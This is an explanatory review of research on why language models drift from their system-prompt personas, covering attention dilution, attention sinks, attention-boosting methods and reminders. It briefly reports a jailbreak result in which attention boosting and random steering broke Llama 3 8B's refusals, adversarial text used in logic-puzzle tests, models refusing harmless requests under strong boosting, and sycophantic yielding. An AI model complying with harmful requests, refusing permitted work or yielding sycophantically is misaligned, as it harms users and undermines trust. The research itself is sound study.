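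Untrained copies of the models, with random weights, had a lower α in the same layers, mostly between 0.2 and 0.5, so training made the prompt's effect fade faster. Xiang traces this to relay, in which a token in the passage takes information from earlier passage tokens that have already absorbed some of the prompt, rather than from the prompt itself. In untrained Pythia-160M, relay carried 73% to 97% of the late difference in the layers after the first, but training weakened it early on.

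Relay still seems to account for about half of the late difference in most layers of the trained model, although the two routes partly cancel and are hard to separate. The attention share counts only the weight on the prompt's own tokens, so it misses the influence that arrives by relay.

All five models were small, with 160 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and none of the decay measurements used a model trained for chat. The prompts in the main tests averaged about 30 tokens, and the passages were at most 2,048 tokens long. A large chat model with a long system prompt may behave quite differently.

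Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026), in *Production and Perception in LLMs*, found a similar decline in the prompt's effect on models' output probabilities. They had Llama 3.1 8B write short poems, then calculated the probability it would have given each token if the prompt had asked it to rate the poem instead. According to their fitted curve, the average gap between the two probabilities fell from about 0.041 at the tenth token to 0.020 at the hundredth. In Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, the gap seemed to be levelling off at a higher value than the gap between two prompts that both asked for a poem. With only 100 tokens per poem, the long-run level is uncertain.

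### What the theorem says

Xiang also proves a limit on how large the difference can be. For a model with L layers and prompts of at most P tokens,

difference after t tokens ≤ C · P · (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t

where C depends on the model but not on P or t. Dilution provides the division by t. Each layer after the first allows another round of relay, which can add at most one logarithmic factor. Logarithms grow so slowly that t eventually wins, and the limit falls towards zero. If the text after two prompts is the same, the model's next-token probabilities must therefore become the same too.

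The theorem covers most standard models, provided that activations never come too close to zero before normalization. Xiang checked this condition on the texts in the study but did not prove that it always holds.

The limit isn't useful for texts of the length Xiang measured, because C is enormous. C must allow for the strongest preference a head might have for one token over another, like the factor of ten in the earlier example. In the early layers of trained Pythia-160M, the gap between the most and least favoured tokens was typically a factor of more than ten million. With a 30-token prompt, dilution is guaranteed to overcome such a preference only after hundreds of millions of tokens. The theorem therefore neither predicts nor contradicts the measured exponents of 0.55 to 0.7.

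### Cancelling the dilution

To test whether dilution causes the decay, Xiang raised the attention scores of the prompt's tokens by an amount that grew with the logarithm of the text's length. If attention were otherwise even, this would exactly cancel the dilution. This boost lowered α from 0.65 to 0.25 in a late layer of trained Pythia-160M. Tuning the boost separately for each head lowered α to about zero, so the difference stopped shrinking.

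The tuned boost also more than doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, so the model was no longer working normally. As a control, Xiang applied the simpler boost to an equally long stretch at the start of the passage. In the late layer, this lowered α to 0.53, a much smaller drop than the real boost caused. In a middle layer, though, the control lowered α from 0.56 to 0.34, about half the effect of the real boost, which lowered it to 0.11. Xiang attributes this to the tokens' position straight after the prompt, where they already carry some of its information, which fits the relay results.

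The experiment changes attention and observes the effect on activations, so it is stronger evidence than a correlation. In these models, the decay depends on dilution. But the prompt is the only text that differs between the runs, so it is not surprising that giving it more weight makes the activations differ more.

A lasting difference in activations also may not keep a model in character. The activations might still reflect rain rather than snow after the model has stopped following the prompt's instructions. Xiang's small tests of behaviour are more relevant to personas. In those tests, a similar boost helped chat models keep replying in French, but the gains in multi-turn conversations were not statistically significant.

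### High attention, little effect

Some tokens, called attention sinks, get a lot of attention but contribute little. According to *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), the 4,096th token of a text often gives more than half of its attention to the first token in all but the bottom two layers. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's value vector, which holds the information a head would copy from it, is unusually small, so a large attention weight on that token adds little.

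A head's weights have to add up to 1, even when it has nothing useful to copy. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that a sink gives the head somewhere harmless to put that weight, which keeps it from mixing too much information between tokens. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites a recent analysis for the opposing view that sinks hold information about the text as a whole and affect the output.

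Sinks can make the attention share misleading because the first token usually belongs to the system prompt or comes just before it. Suppose a head puts 60% of its weight on the first token of a 100-token prompt and spreads the rest evenly over all later tokens. As the context grows from 200 to 2,000 tokens, the prompt's measured share falls only from 80% to 62%, while the weight on its other 99 tokens falls from 20% to 2%. Li and colleagues' formula starts counting at the first token, so their figures may include a sink. In Xiang's fully trained models, sinks dominated the weights, and attention to the prompt no longer predicted how fast the prompt's effect faded. But the fading appeared before the sinks did in Pythia-160M's training, so the sinks did not start it.

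Santana and Vico (2026), in *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*, found a similar mismatch between attention and behaviour. They gave Qwen3.5-4B a command-line tool that always failed. Once the model had tried at least five times and its uncertainty had risen, they inserted a message or, in one condition, nothing. Over 300 episodes, they recorded whether it eventually gave up:

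| Inserted message | Attention to the message | Gave up |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8% |
| Technical notice, impersonal | 0.250 | 8% |
| Technical notice, first person | 0.295 | 12% |
| Reassurance, first person | 0.427 | 36% |
| Reassurance, impersonal | 0.466 | 14% |
| First-person reassurance with its words scrambled | 0.548 | 8% |

The scrambled message got the most attention but had no measurable effect on how often the model gave up. The only message with a clear effect ranked third in attention.

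This is limited evidence about personas. The messages arrived in the middle of a task and were not system prompts. Santana and Vico measured attention in only one layer of a small model, and most of the model's layers use a different kind of attention. They also compared different messages, and nonsense may attract attention without giving the model anything to act on. Their results show that attention does not reliably predict which text will change behaviour, but a sensible instruction might still have more effect if it got more attention.

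### When the conversation carries the persona

Xiang's theorem compares two prompts followed by the same text, but in an actual conversation the prompt affects what the model writes, and those words stay in the context. A model told to answer in French writes a French sentence, which makes more French likely even if the instruction itself has little influence left.

Xiang tested this by letting models continue freely from different prompts and training a simple classifier to identify each text's prompt from the generated words. After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer detect a one-word change, a paraphrase or a change of genre in the prompt. It could still detect a change of language 81% of the time in a small Qwen model and 84% of the time in Pythia-160M, compared with 50% for guessing.

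There is also evidence that a conversation can maintain a persona after the prompt is gone. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, investigated an agent called Paul, built on Claude Opus 4.5, that suddenly began to refer to Paul as somebody else. This happened because a software fault made the program send the persona prompt when a session started but not when it resumed, although the earlier conversation was still there.

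Fraile Navarro reproduced the fault deliberately. Each session included between 1 and 15 automated status checks, followed by a message from a person. The agent did not fail in any of the 20 sessions where the persona prompt was present on every turn. It failed in 37 of the 40 sessions where the prompt was present only on the first turn, for example by treating the message as meant for Paul rather than itself. More status checks did not make failure more likely. When the prompt was restored, the agent resumed the Paul persona in all 10 sessions that tested this.

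When a conversation full of references to the persona replaced the status checks, the agent showed no such confusion about its identity in 20 sessions, even without the prompt. The conversation history apparently maintained the persona in place of the prompt, although the two set-ups differed in both content and format. The agent's identity may also have changed in some of these sessions without any visible sign. In another experiment, 10 agents without the prompt seemed normal when the user's message did not mention Paul, but all 10 said they were Claude when asked.

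This behavioural experiment shows that the presence of the prompt can determine whether a model keeps its persona. It does not show that gradual dilution has the same effect, because the prompt was either fully present or missing. It also covers only one model in one piece of software.

A model's earlier replies can also weaken its persona. When Qin and colleagues replaced a model's earlier replies with correct ones, the model followed the system prompt better in later turns, at least in conversations whose turns built on one another. One lapse may therefore make the next more likely, which could contribute to drift even if attention to the system prompt stayed the same. This may also help explain why Li and colleagues' agents gradually adopted their partners' instructions.

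### Reverting to the assistant

A rival explanation is that the model reverts to the assistant persona, its trained default. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes one version, in which a model without a human partner settles into whatever manner its training reinforced most. The results of Luz de Araujo and colleagues fit the rival explanation, because the characters' personality scores moved towards those of the same models without a persona, especially in the task dialogues.

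Paul's replacement by "Claude" fits too, but the agent could also have been following the instructions it still had. When the persona prompt disappeared, the coding software's own system prompt remained, and it may have identified the model as Claude.

Models can also drift away from their default assistant persona. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured how assistant-like models' activations were during conversations with no system prompt. The activations stayed in the usual range when the subject was coding or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Because these models started at the default, the results don't test for drift towards it, but they do suggest that its pull is not strong enough to hold a model there on every subject.

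Leins and colleagues point out that sycophancy, a tendency to say what the user seems to want, may add to the problem. A Socratic tutor that gives the answer after a student's third plea may be yielding to the student, and the system prompt's share of attention may have little to do with it.

These explanations are compatible. Dilution could weaken the prompt's influence, while training and the conversation determine what the model does instead. Their relative importance probably varies. Dilution is a poor explanation for failures in the first reply, when the prompt's share of the text is largest. The trained default is a more likely cause of those failures, such as Dong and colleagues' struggling student, who was still good at maths. Dilution also can't fully explain drift in long coding sessions, because Ding and colleagues found that compressing the earlier conversation did not reliably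 undo it. Dilution is a more plausible cause when a model follows an instruction at first and gradually stops, but the experiments described here do not separate its effect from that of the model's own earlier lapses.

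## What happens when attention to the system prompt is raised?

Raising a model's attention to its system prompt usually makes the model follow the prompt more closely. If the increase is too large or applied to too many attention heads, the model starts to neglect the user's question. Four published methods raise attention to the system prompt, and they differ less than their formulas suggest. The tests described here used models from 2024 or earlier, so the effects may be larger or smaller in current models.

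### Split-softmax

Split-softmax, the method of Li and colleagues, changes the attention weights just after the softmax, in every head of every layer. If π is a head's attention share, the method replaces it with πᵏ. The exponent k is the control strength, and it lies between 0 and 1:

new weight of a system prompt token = old weight × πᵏ / π

new weight of any other token = old weight × (1 − πᵏ) / (1 − π)

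The attention weights still add up to 1, and the ratios between tokens within each group stay the same. An exponent of 1 changes nothing, and smaller exponents shift more attention to the system prompt.

Suppose the system prompt's share of a head's attention is 0.10 and k is 0.5. The new share is 0.10^0.5, or 0.316, so each system prompt token gets 3.16 times its old weight. The total for all other tokens falls from 0.90 to 0.684, so each of them keeps about 76% of its weight.

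The multiplier for the prompt's tokens is π^(k−1), which is largest where the share is smallest. With k at 0.5, it is 1.4 for a share of 0.50, 3.2 for 0.10 and 10 for 0.01, so the method has the largest proportional effect in heads that have almost stopped attending to the prompt. But it sets no minimum share. It raises a share of 0.01 to 0.10 but a share of 0.0001 only to 0.01, so a share that keeps shrinking still approaches zero, only more slowly.

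Attention sinks can prevent this from working. In the earlier example of a sink, the system prompt's measured share was still 62% at 2,000 tokens, but only 2% fell on the tokens that hold the instruction. Split-softmax gives such a head only a small boost, and nearly all of it goes to the first token. With k at 0.5, the first token's weight rises from 60% to 76% and the instruction's from 2% to 2.5%, while the conversation's falls from 38% to 21%. Xiang avoided this problem in the dilution experiment by leaving the first token out of the boost. *SinkTrack* (Liu, Chen and Wang, 2026) instead writes information from the instruction into the first token's vector.

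In Li and colleagues' tests, stronger settings made the model more obedient and lowered its MMLU accuracy.

### Four methods in one notation

The other three methods let the user mark any part of the input for emphasis, including a system prompt.

- PASTA, from Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, works in selected heads only. It multiplies the weight of every unmarked token by a small number a, usually 0.01, and rescales the weights to add up to 1.
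- SpotLight, from Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, works in every head and has a target share ψ. If a head's share is below the target, it adds log(ψ/π) to the marked tokens' attention scores before the softmax.
- InstABoost, from Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, adds the same constant B to those scores in every head.

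Softmax takes the exponential of each score, so adding B to a score multiplies that token's weight by e^B before the rescaling. All four methods therefore multiply the marked tokens' weight, relative to everything else, by some factor M:

new share = Mπ / (Mπ + 1 − π)

PASTA's new share is π / (π + a(1 − π)). Dividing the top and bottom by a gives the formula above with M = 1/a. Within one head, multiplying attention to everything else by 0.01 therefore has the same effect as multiplying attention to the instruction by 100, which InstABoost would do with a B of about 4.6. Zhang and colleagues point out this equivalence and say they chose to shrink attention to the other tokens because the arithmetic is more stable. The methods differ in which heads they change and whether M depends on the head's current share.

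For SpotLight, M is ψ/π, where ψ is the target share and π is the old share, so the new share is ψ / (ψ + 1 − π). This is close to ψ / (1 + ψ) when the old share is tiny, and it equals ψ only if the old share already did. Venkateswaran and Contractor prove that the original formula approaches the target from below, although Guardieiro and colleagues describe SpotLight as guaranteeing at least the target. With a target of 0.3, the new share is between 0.23 and 0.30. With Venkateswaran and Contractor's usual target of 0.1, the shortfall is less than one percentage point.

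The table applies the formulas to a 100-token system prompt in a head that spreads its attention evenly, as the text grows.

| Method | M | Share at 200 tokens | At 2,000 | At 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Split-softmax, k = 0.5 | 1 + 1/√π | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| InstABoost, M = 5 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| PASTA, a = 0.01, in a selected head | 100 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.33 |
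| SpotLight, ψ = 0.3 | 0.3/π if π is below 0.3, otherwise 1 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Only SpotLight stops the decline. It also doesn't change a head whose share is already high, whereas InstABoost raises the share most in absolute terms at the start of a conversation, when an increase is least needed. But SpotLight requires a larger M as the conversation grows. At 20,000 tokens its M is 60, compared with 15 for split-softmax and 5 for InstABoost.

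### Competing rules

Guardieiro and colleagues explain both the benefit and the harm with Logicbreaks, a simplified account of a language model. In this account, a layer applies rules of the form "if these facts hold, add that fact". Some rules come from the instruction and others from the rest of the text, and attention sets how much each rule counts.

A Socratic tutor's system prompt might include the rule that the tutor should respond to a request for the answer with a guiding question. A student who writes "please just tell me" adds a competing rule that favours giving the answer. The student's equation also adds competing rules, in the sense that they come from outside the system prompt, but the tutor needs them to ask a sensible question.

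Suppose m instruction rules and c competing rules apply at some step, all with equal weight before the boost. After it, their weights are:

each instruction rule: M / (mM + c)

each competing rule: 1 / (mM + c)

The student's plea now has to be (mM + c) / (m + c) times as strong to override the instruction. With two instruction rules (m = 2) and 18 competing rules (c = 18), this factor is 28/20, or 1.4, when M is 5, and 58/20, or 2.9, when M is 20.

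The rules from the equation lose weight by the same factor. Each starts at 0.050 and falls to 0.036 when M is 5 and to 0.017 when M is 20. If a rule needs a weight of, say, 0.03 to have any effect, the equation's rules no longer affect the tutor when M is 20. The tutor will still ask a question, as its role requires, but not one about the student's problem. In this account, such over-focus is a side effect of the protection, because the boost weakens the plea and the equation equally.

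The theory covers only simple if-then logic and doesn't give a limit on how large a boost a real model can take. Guardieiro and colleagues tested it on a model trained to solve artificial logic puzzles, adding text designed to make the model forget a fact or ignore a rule. The larger the boost, the more times they had to repeat that text before it worked. Accuracy on ordinary puzzles fell only from 99.6% to 99.3% at the largest boost, an M of about 12. The experiment therefore supports the theory's claim about protection much better than its claim about over-focus.

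### Fifteen tasks with Llama 3 8B

Guardieiro and colleagues ran a test on a real model, Llama 3 8B, by placing an instruction before a user's query and scoring the replies on 15 tasks. The baselines were the model with no instruction, the model with the instruction alone, PASTA, SpotLight and several kinds of activation steering. Each task had its own measure of success, such as whether a classifier detected the requested emotion. A judge model also rated each reply from 0 to 2 for fluency and for relevance (whether it engaged with the user's question).

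They chose each method's control strength on separate validation examples, picking the setting with the highest success among those with an average fluency of at least 1. SpotLight's target could range from 0.1 to 0.3 and InstABoost's M from 1 to 20. PASTA kept a fixed strength of 0.01 and a fixed rule for choosing heads, so it didn't benefit from this tuning. They didn't consider relevance when choosing, so a setting that produced fluent prose but ignored the question would have qualified.

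| Method | AI persona | Emotion | Jailbreak | Question answering | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 16.0% | 4.3% | 0.6% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Instruction only | 86.0% | 69.3% | 0.0% | 62.5% | 64.0% |
| PASTA | 88.5% | 82.3% | 0.0% | 56.0% | 58.0% |
| SpotLight | 79.0% | 92.7% | 2.5% | 58.0% | 58.0% |
| InstABoost | 92.5% | 88.0% | 59.4% | 62.5% | 62.0% |

Most of the effect came from the written instruction. Raising attention to it with InstABoost added 6.5 points on the AI persona tasks, though the 95% confidence intervals overlap. InstABoost added about 19 points on the emotion tasks, where SpotLight did better, and nothing on question answering or toxicity.

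The jailbreak results are the most striking but probably the least informative. InstABoost got the model to comply with harmful requests 59% of the time, while the instruction alone never did. But random activation steering, included as a control, succeeded 82.5% of the time. Refusals seem easy to disrupt in this model, so InstABoost's success may not come from closer attention to what the instruction said.

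Guardieiro and colleagues then varied the control strength on two tasks. As strength rose, activation steering became less fluent, while the attention methods mostly stayed fluent. Relevance fell steeply with SpotLight but only slightly with InstABoost. In one example, the model was instructed to be sad and the user asked, "How do you define art?" With a SpotLight target of 0.2, the model's answer included a lot of sighing and called art a reflection of human experience. With a target of 0.4, the model only described its own sadness, partly in words that seem to come from the instruction, and scored 0 for relevance. With InstABoost, the model still defined art when M was 19, although its fluency score had dropped from 2 to 1.

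This comparison is less fair to SpotLight than it appears. The target of 0.4 is outside the range used for the main results and is four times the 0.1 that SpotLight's developers use. The plots also align InstABoost's M values of 3 to 19 with SpotLight's targets of 0.1 to 0.9, but there is no reason to think these settings are equally strong. Plotting relevance against success would have avoided this problem.

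Guardieiro and colleagues say that SpotLight's growing push leaves too little attention for the user's text, but the total amount left can't be the whole explanation. With a target of 0.4, text outside the instruction, including the user's, keeps at least 60% of the attention in any head that SpotLight changes. InstABoost with an M of 19 leaves less than that in every head where the instruction's share started above about 3.4%. A likelier cause is SpotLight's effect on heads that normally ignore the instruction. If the instruction starts with 0.1% of such a head's attention, SpotLight raises its share to 29%, while InstABoost raises it to 2%. SpotLight may therefore interrupt heads that were doing other work, such as reading the question.

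### SpotLight at its usual setting

Venkateswaran and Contractor tested their method, SpotLight, with a target of 0.1 on seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and found few signs of over-focus. The share of IFEval prompts on which a model obeyed every rule rose by 5 to 11 percentage points in all seven. But the baselines were oddly low. Qwen2.5-7B obeyed 59% of individual rules without SpotLight and 66% with it, whereas Qi and colleagues reported 80.6% for the same model with no help. Venkateswaran and Contractor had another model rewrite the prompts to separate the rules from the tasks, which may have made the rules easier to miss. If so, some of the gain could come from offsetting that effect.

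Another version, with five user turns, comes closest to a test of drift. Accuracy fell by an average of 18.2% over the conversation without SpotLight and by 9.3% with it.

The main evidence that SpotLight preserves task performance is weaker. On HotpotQA, where a model has to combine facts from two of ten paragraphs, SpotLight raised the share of exactly correct answers by 2 to 6 percentage points. But the extra attention went to the paragraphs with the supporting facts, not to an instruction. Directing attention to the evidence should help a model answer, so the result doesn't show how well the model would use the evidence if the extra attention went to a persona.

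In a more relevant test, the system prompt listed harmful topics and told the model to refuse requests about them. At the usual target, the models refused more harmful requests and, on average, answered harmless ones about as often as before, though two models answered slightly fewer. At higher targets, the models also refused more harmless requests. PASTA, which uses a strong, fixed adjustment, made two of the models refuse every harmless request.

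SpotLight also slowed replies by 3% to 33% in the two models Venkateswaran and Contractor timed, and it used more memory because it prevents some methods of reusing earlier calculations.

### Which heads to change

PASTA steers only selected attention heads, because steering every head made LLaMA-7B, an open model from 2023, worse at one task than no steering. To select them, the method steers one head at a time on about 1,000 examples from each of several tasks, ranks the heads by the results, and keeps those that rank highly on every task.

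This task shows over-focus clearly. The model read a short biography and was then instructed to give the person's occupation in JSON, a strict data format. PASTA raised attention to that instruction. A reply counted as correct only if it was valid JSON containing the right occupation.

| Model | Heads selected on | Valid JSON | Valid and correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | No steering | 60.0% | 54.9% |
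| LLaMA-7B | Three other tasks | 88.2% | 49.1% |
| LLaMA-7B | This task and the others | 96.6% | 85.1% |
| GPT-J | No steering | 28.8% | 25.1% |
| GPT-J | Three other tasks | 46.7% | 34.7% |
| GPT-J | This task and the others | 91.5% | 18.6% |
| GPT-J | This task only | 85.7% | 79.4% |

Raising attention in one set of heads made GPT-J, a model from 2021, produce valid JSON three times as often, but only about a fifth of those valid replies named the right occupation, down from 87% before. Raising it in a different set produced nearly as much valid JSON, and 93% of those replies named the right occupation. The harm therefore depends on which heads are changed as well as how much attention is added. Someone with a new persona would have no examples of it to use in choosing heads. They would be in the same position as in three other tasks, where LLaMA-7B followed the format better but gave fewer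 correct answers overall.

As Zhang and colleagues steered more attention heads, LLaMA-7B produced more valid JSON, but beyond some point it got fewer occupations right. They recommend steering 50 to 150 heads.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, found that an even smaller group of heads worked best for raising attention to a relevant document. They gave Llama 3.2 3B a question and 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. They ranked the model's 672 heads by how much attention each gave that document while the model answered, then applied split-softmax to the top heads, with the document in place of the system prompt.

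Accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.916 with an exponent of 0.1 on the top 20 heads, which is higher than the 0.847 the model scored when it saw only the right document. Lowering attention in the same 20 heads cut accuracy to as little as 0.32, close to the 0.276 it scored without the document. A somewhat milder change to attention in fewer than 20 random heads made almost no difference. So about 3% of the heads seem to control most of the document's effect on the answer.

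Accuracy declined as the researchers added heads beyond the top 20, and with 600 heads and an exponent of 0.1 it fell below the original 0.59. That exponent raises an attention share from 0.001 to 0.50, so heads whose function didn't involve the document were forced to put about half their attention on it. Even extra attention to the right answer can lower accuracy if it displaces enough of the other heads' normal function.

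Users could not expect the gain to 0.916, because the researchers had to specify which document held the answer. When they instead trained small adjustments that let the heads find that document, accuracy reached 67.1%. A system prompt is easier in this respect because its position is always known. But the heads that look up facts in a document may not be the ones that keep a model acting as a Socratic tutor, and Zhu and colleagues didn't test instructions or personas.

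SpotLight and InstABoost often help even though they change every head, which seems to contradict PASTA. In Llama 3.1 8B, Venkateswaran and Contractor found that changing a single layer, or a single head in one layer, often did worse than no change, while changing all layers and heads did best. The results probably differ because PASTA raises attention more strongly. Its M is 100, while InstABoost's was at most 20, and SpotLight with a target of 0.1 never raises a head's share above 0.1. A small increase seems safe in every head, and a large one only in a few well-chosen heads, although none of these studies varied both the strength and the choice of heads on a persona.

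### Repeating the instruction instead of following it

Xiang's boost, designed to cancel dilution, grows with the length of the text. It uses

M = (n / P)ˢ

where n is the number of tokens so far, P is the length of the prompt and s is the control strength. With a 30-token prompt and s at 0.5, M is 10 after 3,000 tokens.

Perplexity in Pythia-160M rose by 2.6% at that strength and by 16.1% at full strength (s = 1). The test text was unrelated to the prompt, so attention to the prompt did little to help predict it. Perplexity might rise less in a conversation that the prompt is meant to guide.

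The smallest chat model became much more obedient. When Xiang told Qwen2.5-0.5B to answer only in French and had it write 2,048 tokens, the share of replies entirely in French rose from 31% to 94% with s at 0.5. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version, it rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%, depending on the boost. Xiang measured perplexity in different models, so the two results can't be combined into a trade-off. Perplexity on unrelated text is also a poor measure of reply quality.

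When attention to the system prompt was raised, the share of the larger Qwen model's outputs that talked about the instruction in their second half rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%. This is another drawback, visible in the replies but not in the French score. Much of this text was filler, because the test made the model keep writing after its story had ended.

Xiang therefore also ran eight-turn conversations in which replies could end naturally. Boosting increased echoing mostly in the first reply, and echoing in the later turns was no more common than without a boost. A constant boost of the same average size, which is what InstABoost applies, produced more echoing in the first reply than the growing boost did (12.9 words per 1,000 compared with 8.6, at the higher of two strengths). This is consistent with a constant boost raising attention to the prompt when it already gets plenty.

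However, the growing boost was no better than the constant one at keeping the model in French. Without a boost, 78% of the conversations stayed in French throughout, compared with 91% for the growing boost and 88% for the constant one at the higher strength. With 32 conversations per condition, none of these differences is statistically significant.

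## How well do reminders of the persona work?

Raising attention to the system prompt requires access to a model's internals, but anyone who can send text to a model can remind it of its persona. In a test with 1,200 conversations, reminders slowed persona drift without stopping it, and most of their effect seemed to wear off within a few messages. The main studies of reminders measured persona consistency or rule-following, so they are little help in judging how much reminders hurt task performance.

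The 1,200 conversations come from Leins and colleagues, who compared three kinds of text:

- A full repeat is the whole persona prompt, word for word, after the phrase "As a reminder of your persona".
- A short reminder tells the model to remember the persona in its system prompt and continue in a way that reflects it.
- A written correction comes from a second model, the monitor, which looks at the latest messages and writes two to four sentences about the behaviour that has slipped.

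### What a reminder costs in context

The study's personas were students with high or moderate symptoms of ADHD. The high-symptom prompt is 164 words, or roughly 220 tokens if three English words make about four tokens. Repeating it in full with its introductory phrase takes about 227 tokens. The short reminder is 19 words, or about 25 tokens.

The number of reminder tokens the model reads depends on whether the reminders stay in the conversation. Leins and colleagues deleted each one after a single reply. On their fixed schedule, the student received a reminder before its 5th, 9th and 13th replies out of 14, so the model read three copies, or about 680 tokens for full repeats. If the reminders had stayed, the model would have reread them for every later reply. It would have read the first copy ten times, the second six times and the third twice, or 18 readings and about 4,100 tokens. Short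 reminders would have used about 75 tokens if deleted and 450 if kept.

If the software adds a reminder before each of n replies, the model reads a total of n copies when each reminder is deleted after the reply, or n(n + 1)/2 when they are all kept. For 100 replies, that is 100 or 5,050 copies. Software can often reuse its calculations for unchanged text, which reduces the computation needed for rereading, but the copies still take up room in the context.

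### Twelve hundred conversations

GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played the students, who told a friend about their school day. Each conversation had 28 messages, half of them from the student. After every four messages, judge models rated the student's visible symptoms from 0 to 54. Each combination of model, symptom level and method had 25 conversations.

On the fixed schedule, reminders followed the second, fourth and sixth ratings. In the other version, a reminder could follow any rating from the second to the sixth, but only if the score had moved at least about 4.3 points from the conversation's first rating. The researchers tested written corrections only in this version.

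| Method | Median number used | First score | Final score | Cut in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 0 | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Full repeat, fixed schedule | 3 | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 3 | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Full repeat, after drift | 4 | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Short reminder, after drift | 5 | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Written correction, after drift | 3 | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

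The percentages in the last column cover only part of the conversation. Scores fell steeply between the first two ratings, before any reminder, so the researchers fitted a separate slope from the second rating onwards:

cut in rate = 1 − (slope with reminders / slope without)

Without reminders, the score fell by 2.39 points per rating. With full repeats on the fixed schedule, it fell by 1.56 points, or 35% less. Over the whole conversation, the students without reminders lost 19.9 points on average. Those with scheduled full repeats lost 13.1 points (34% less), and those with scheduled short reminders lost 16.0 (20% less).

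Full repeats worked better than short reminders overall, but the difference was not statistically significant within either symptom level, and Leins and colleagues call it tentative. For students with moderate symptoms, short reminders did not significantly slow the decline. A short, vague reminder may restore a strong persona but not a subtle one.

Short reminders still worked better than dilution alone would predict. If an attention head spreads its attention evenly over a 2,000-token context, a 220-token persona prompt gets 11% of it. A full repeat of the prompt would raise the persona's share to about 20%, and a short reminder would raise it to only 12%. Yet short reminders had about two-thirds of the effect of a full repeat. Apparently it helps to point the model back to its prompt just before it writes, even when the reminder adds no new description of the persona.

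### How long does a reminder last?

On the fixed schedule, scores stayed roughly level between ratings when a reminder came between them and fell when none did. With full repeats, the average change was a rise of 0.8 points across a reminder and a fall of 5.2 without one. With short reminders, scores fell by 0.6 and 4.8 points respectively. The steep drop at the start of each conversation, which was about 8 points in the group without reminders, exaggerates this contrast. If the drop was similar here, the later stretches without a reminder still lost 3 or 4 points each.

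Leins and colleagues also ran 400 conversations with reminders after each rating from the second to the sixth. At the sixth rating, scores were higher than on the ordinary schedule, by 3.4 points with short reminders and 4.6 with full repeats. At the last rating, which came just after a reminder on both schedules, the differences were only 1.2 and 0.3 points. Extra reminders therefore seem to have raised the score mostly in the messages around them. This also means that the final scores in the table overstate how well the fixed schedule worked, because the researchers took them just after the last reminder.

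The effect was short-lived, which is unsurprising because the software deleted each reminder after one reply. Reminders that stay in the conversation might work for longer, but this study did not test them.

### Waiting for drift

In this study, reminding a model only when it had drifted was not significantly better at slowing drift than reminding it on a schedule, and it used more reminders. The difference was 0.11 points per rating in favour of waiting for drift (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.29).

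This was a weak test of the idea. An average student lost far more than 4.3 points before the first reminder was possible, so most conversations had probably crossed the threshold by then. The version that waited for drift before sending short reminders usually sent all five that it could, so it worked much like a fixed schedule. A higher threshold might have reduced the number of reminders, but waiting for drift means the persona has to slip before the model gets any help.

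### The 87% figure

Written corrections almost stopped the later decline. Students who received them lost 7.7 points over the whole conversation, 61% less than students who got no reminders. At the fitted rate of 0.32 points per rating, the later decline accounts for only about 1.6 of those points, so most of the loss came before the first correction. Earlier corrections might have prevented some of it.

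Some of this success may come from the monitor's access to the same 18 symptom items the judges used to score the result. The monitor used each item's change since the first rating to write an instruction meant to close the gaps. If the restlessness score had dropped, the monitor could tell the student to act restless, and the judges would then look for restlessness in the next few messages.

The judges saw only the conversation, so the corrections must have changed what the students wrote. But a student who mentions fidgeting when prompted may not portray someone with ADHD more convincingly. Human raters, or a second scale that the monitor never saw, could help show whether the portrayal improved.

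The method also combined several things that the other methods lacked: the recent messages, the item scores, a second model's judgment and text written for the situation. Leins and colleagues did not test these separately. Perhaps a monitor that read only the persona and the last four messages would do nearly as well with far fewer model calls. As tested, four judges each had to rate the conversation six times before the last possible correction, which added 24 model calls, plus the monitor's own, to a conversation in which the student speaks 14 times.

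### Does it help to explain the mistake?

Experiments with simpler instructions suggest that explaining a mistake adds little. *We Are What We Repeatedly Do* (Robinette, Hard and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 checkable rules, such as answering in bullet points or never using a certain word. The researchers built conversations of 10, 25 and 50 turns in which the model's replies obeyed the rule, then inserted a reply that broke it. Over the next four turns, they added a message whenever they detected a violation. The table shows how often the model obeyed the rule on the fifth turn.

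| Model | No message | Repeat the rule (30 tokens) | Also explain the breach (50 tokens) | Also supply a corrected reply (80 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.7% | 63.3% | 63.1% | 53.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 46.4% | 77.6% | 77.0% | 73.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.7% | 65.4% | 65.5% | 61.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.0% | 84.3% | 86.3% | 84.8% |

Only Llama 3 70B improved noticeably with the explanation. This is consistent with the success of written corrections, because a one-sentence rule leaves little to explain. A persona covers many behaviours, and a model that rereads the whole description may not identify which ones it has dropped.

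In ten-turn conversations with Gemma 7B, the longest message raised obedience to style rules from 48% to 65% but lowered obedience to security and content rules from 61% to 44%. Many of the security and content rules forbid a word, and the message kept repeating the forbidden word. A Socratic tutor could have the same problem if a correction quoted the answer the tutor should not have given.

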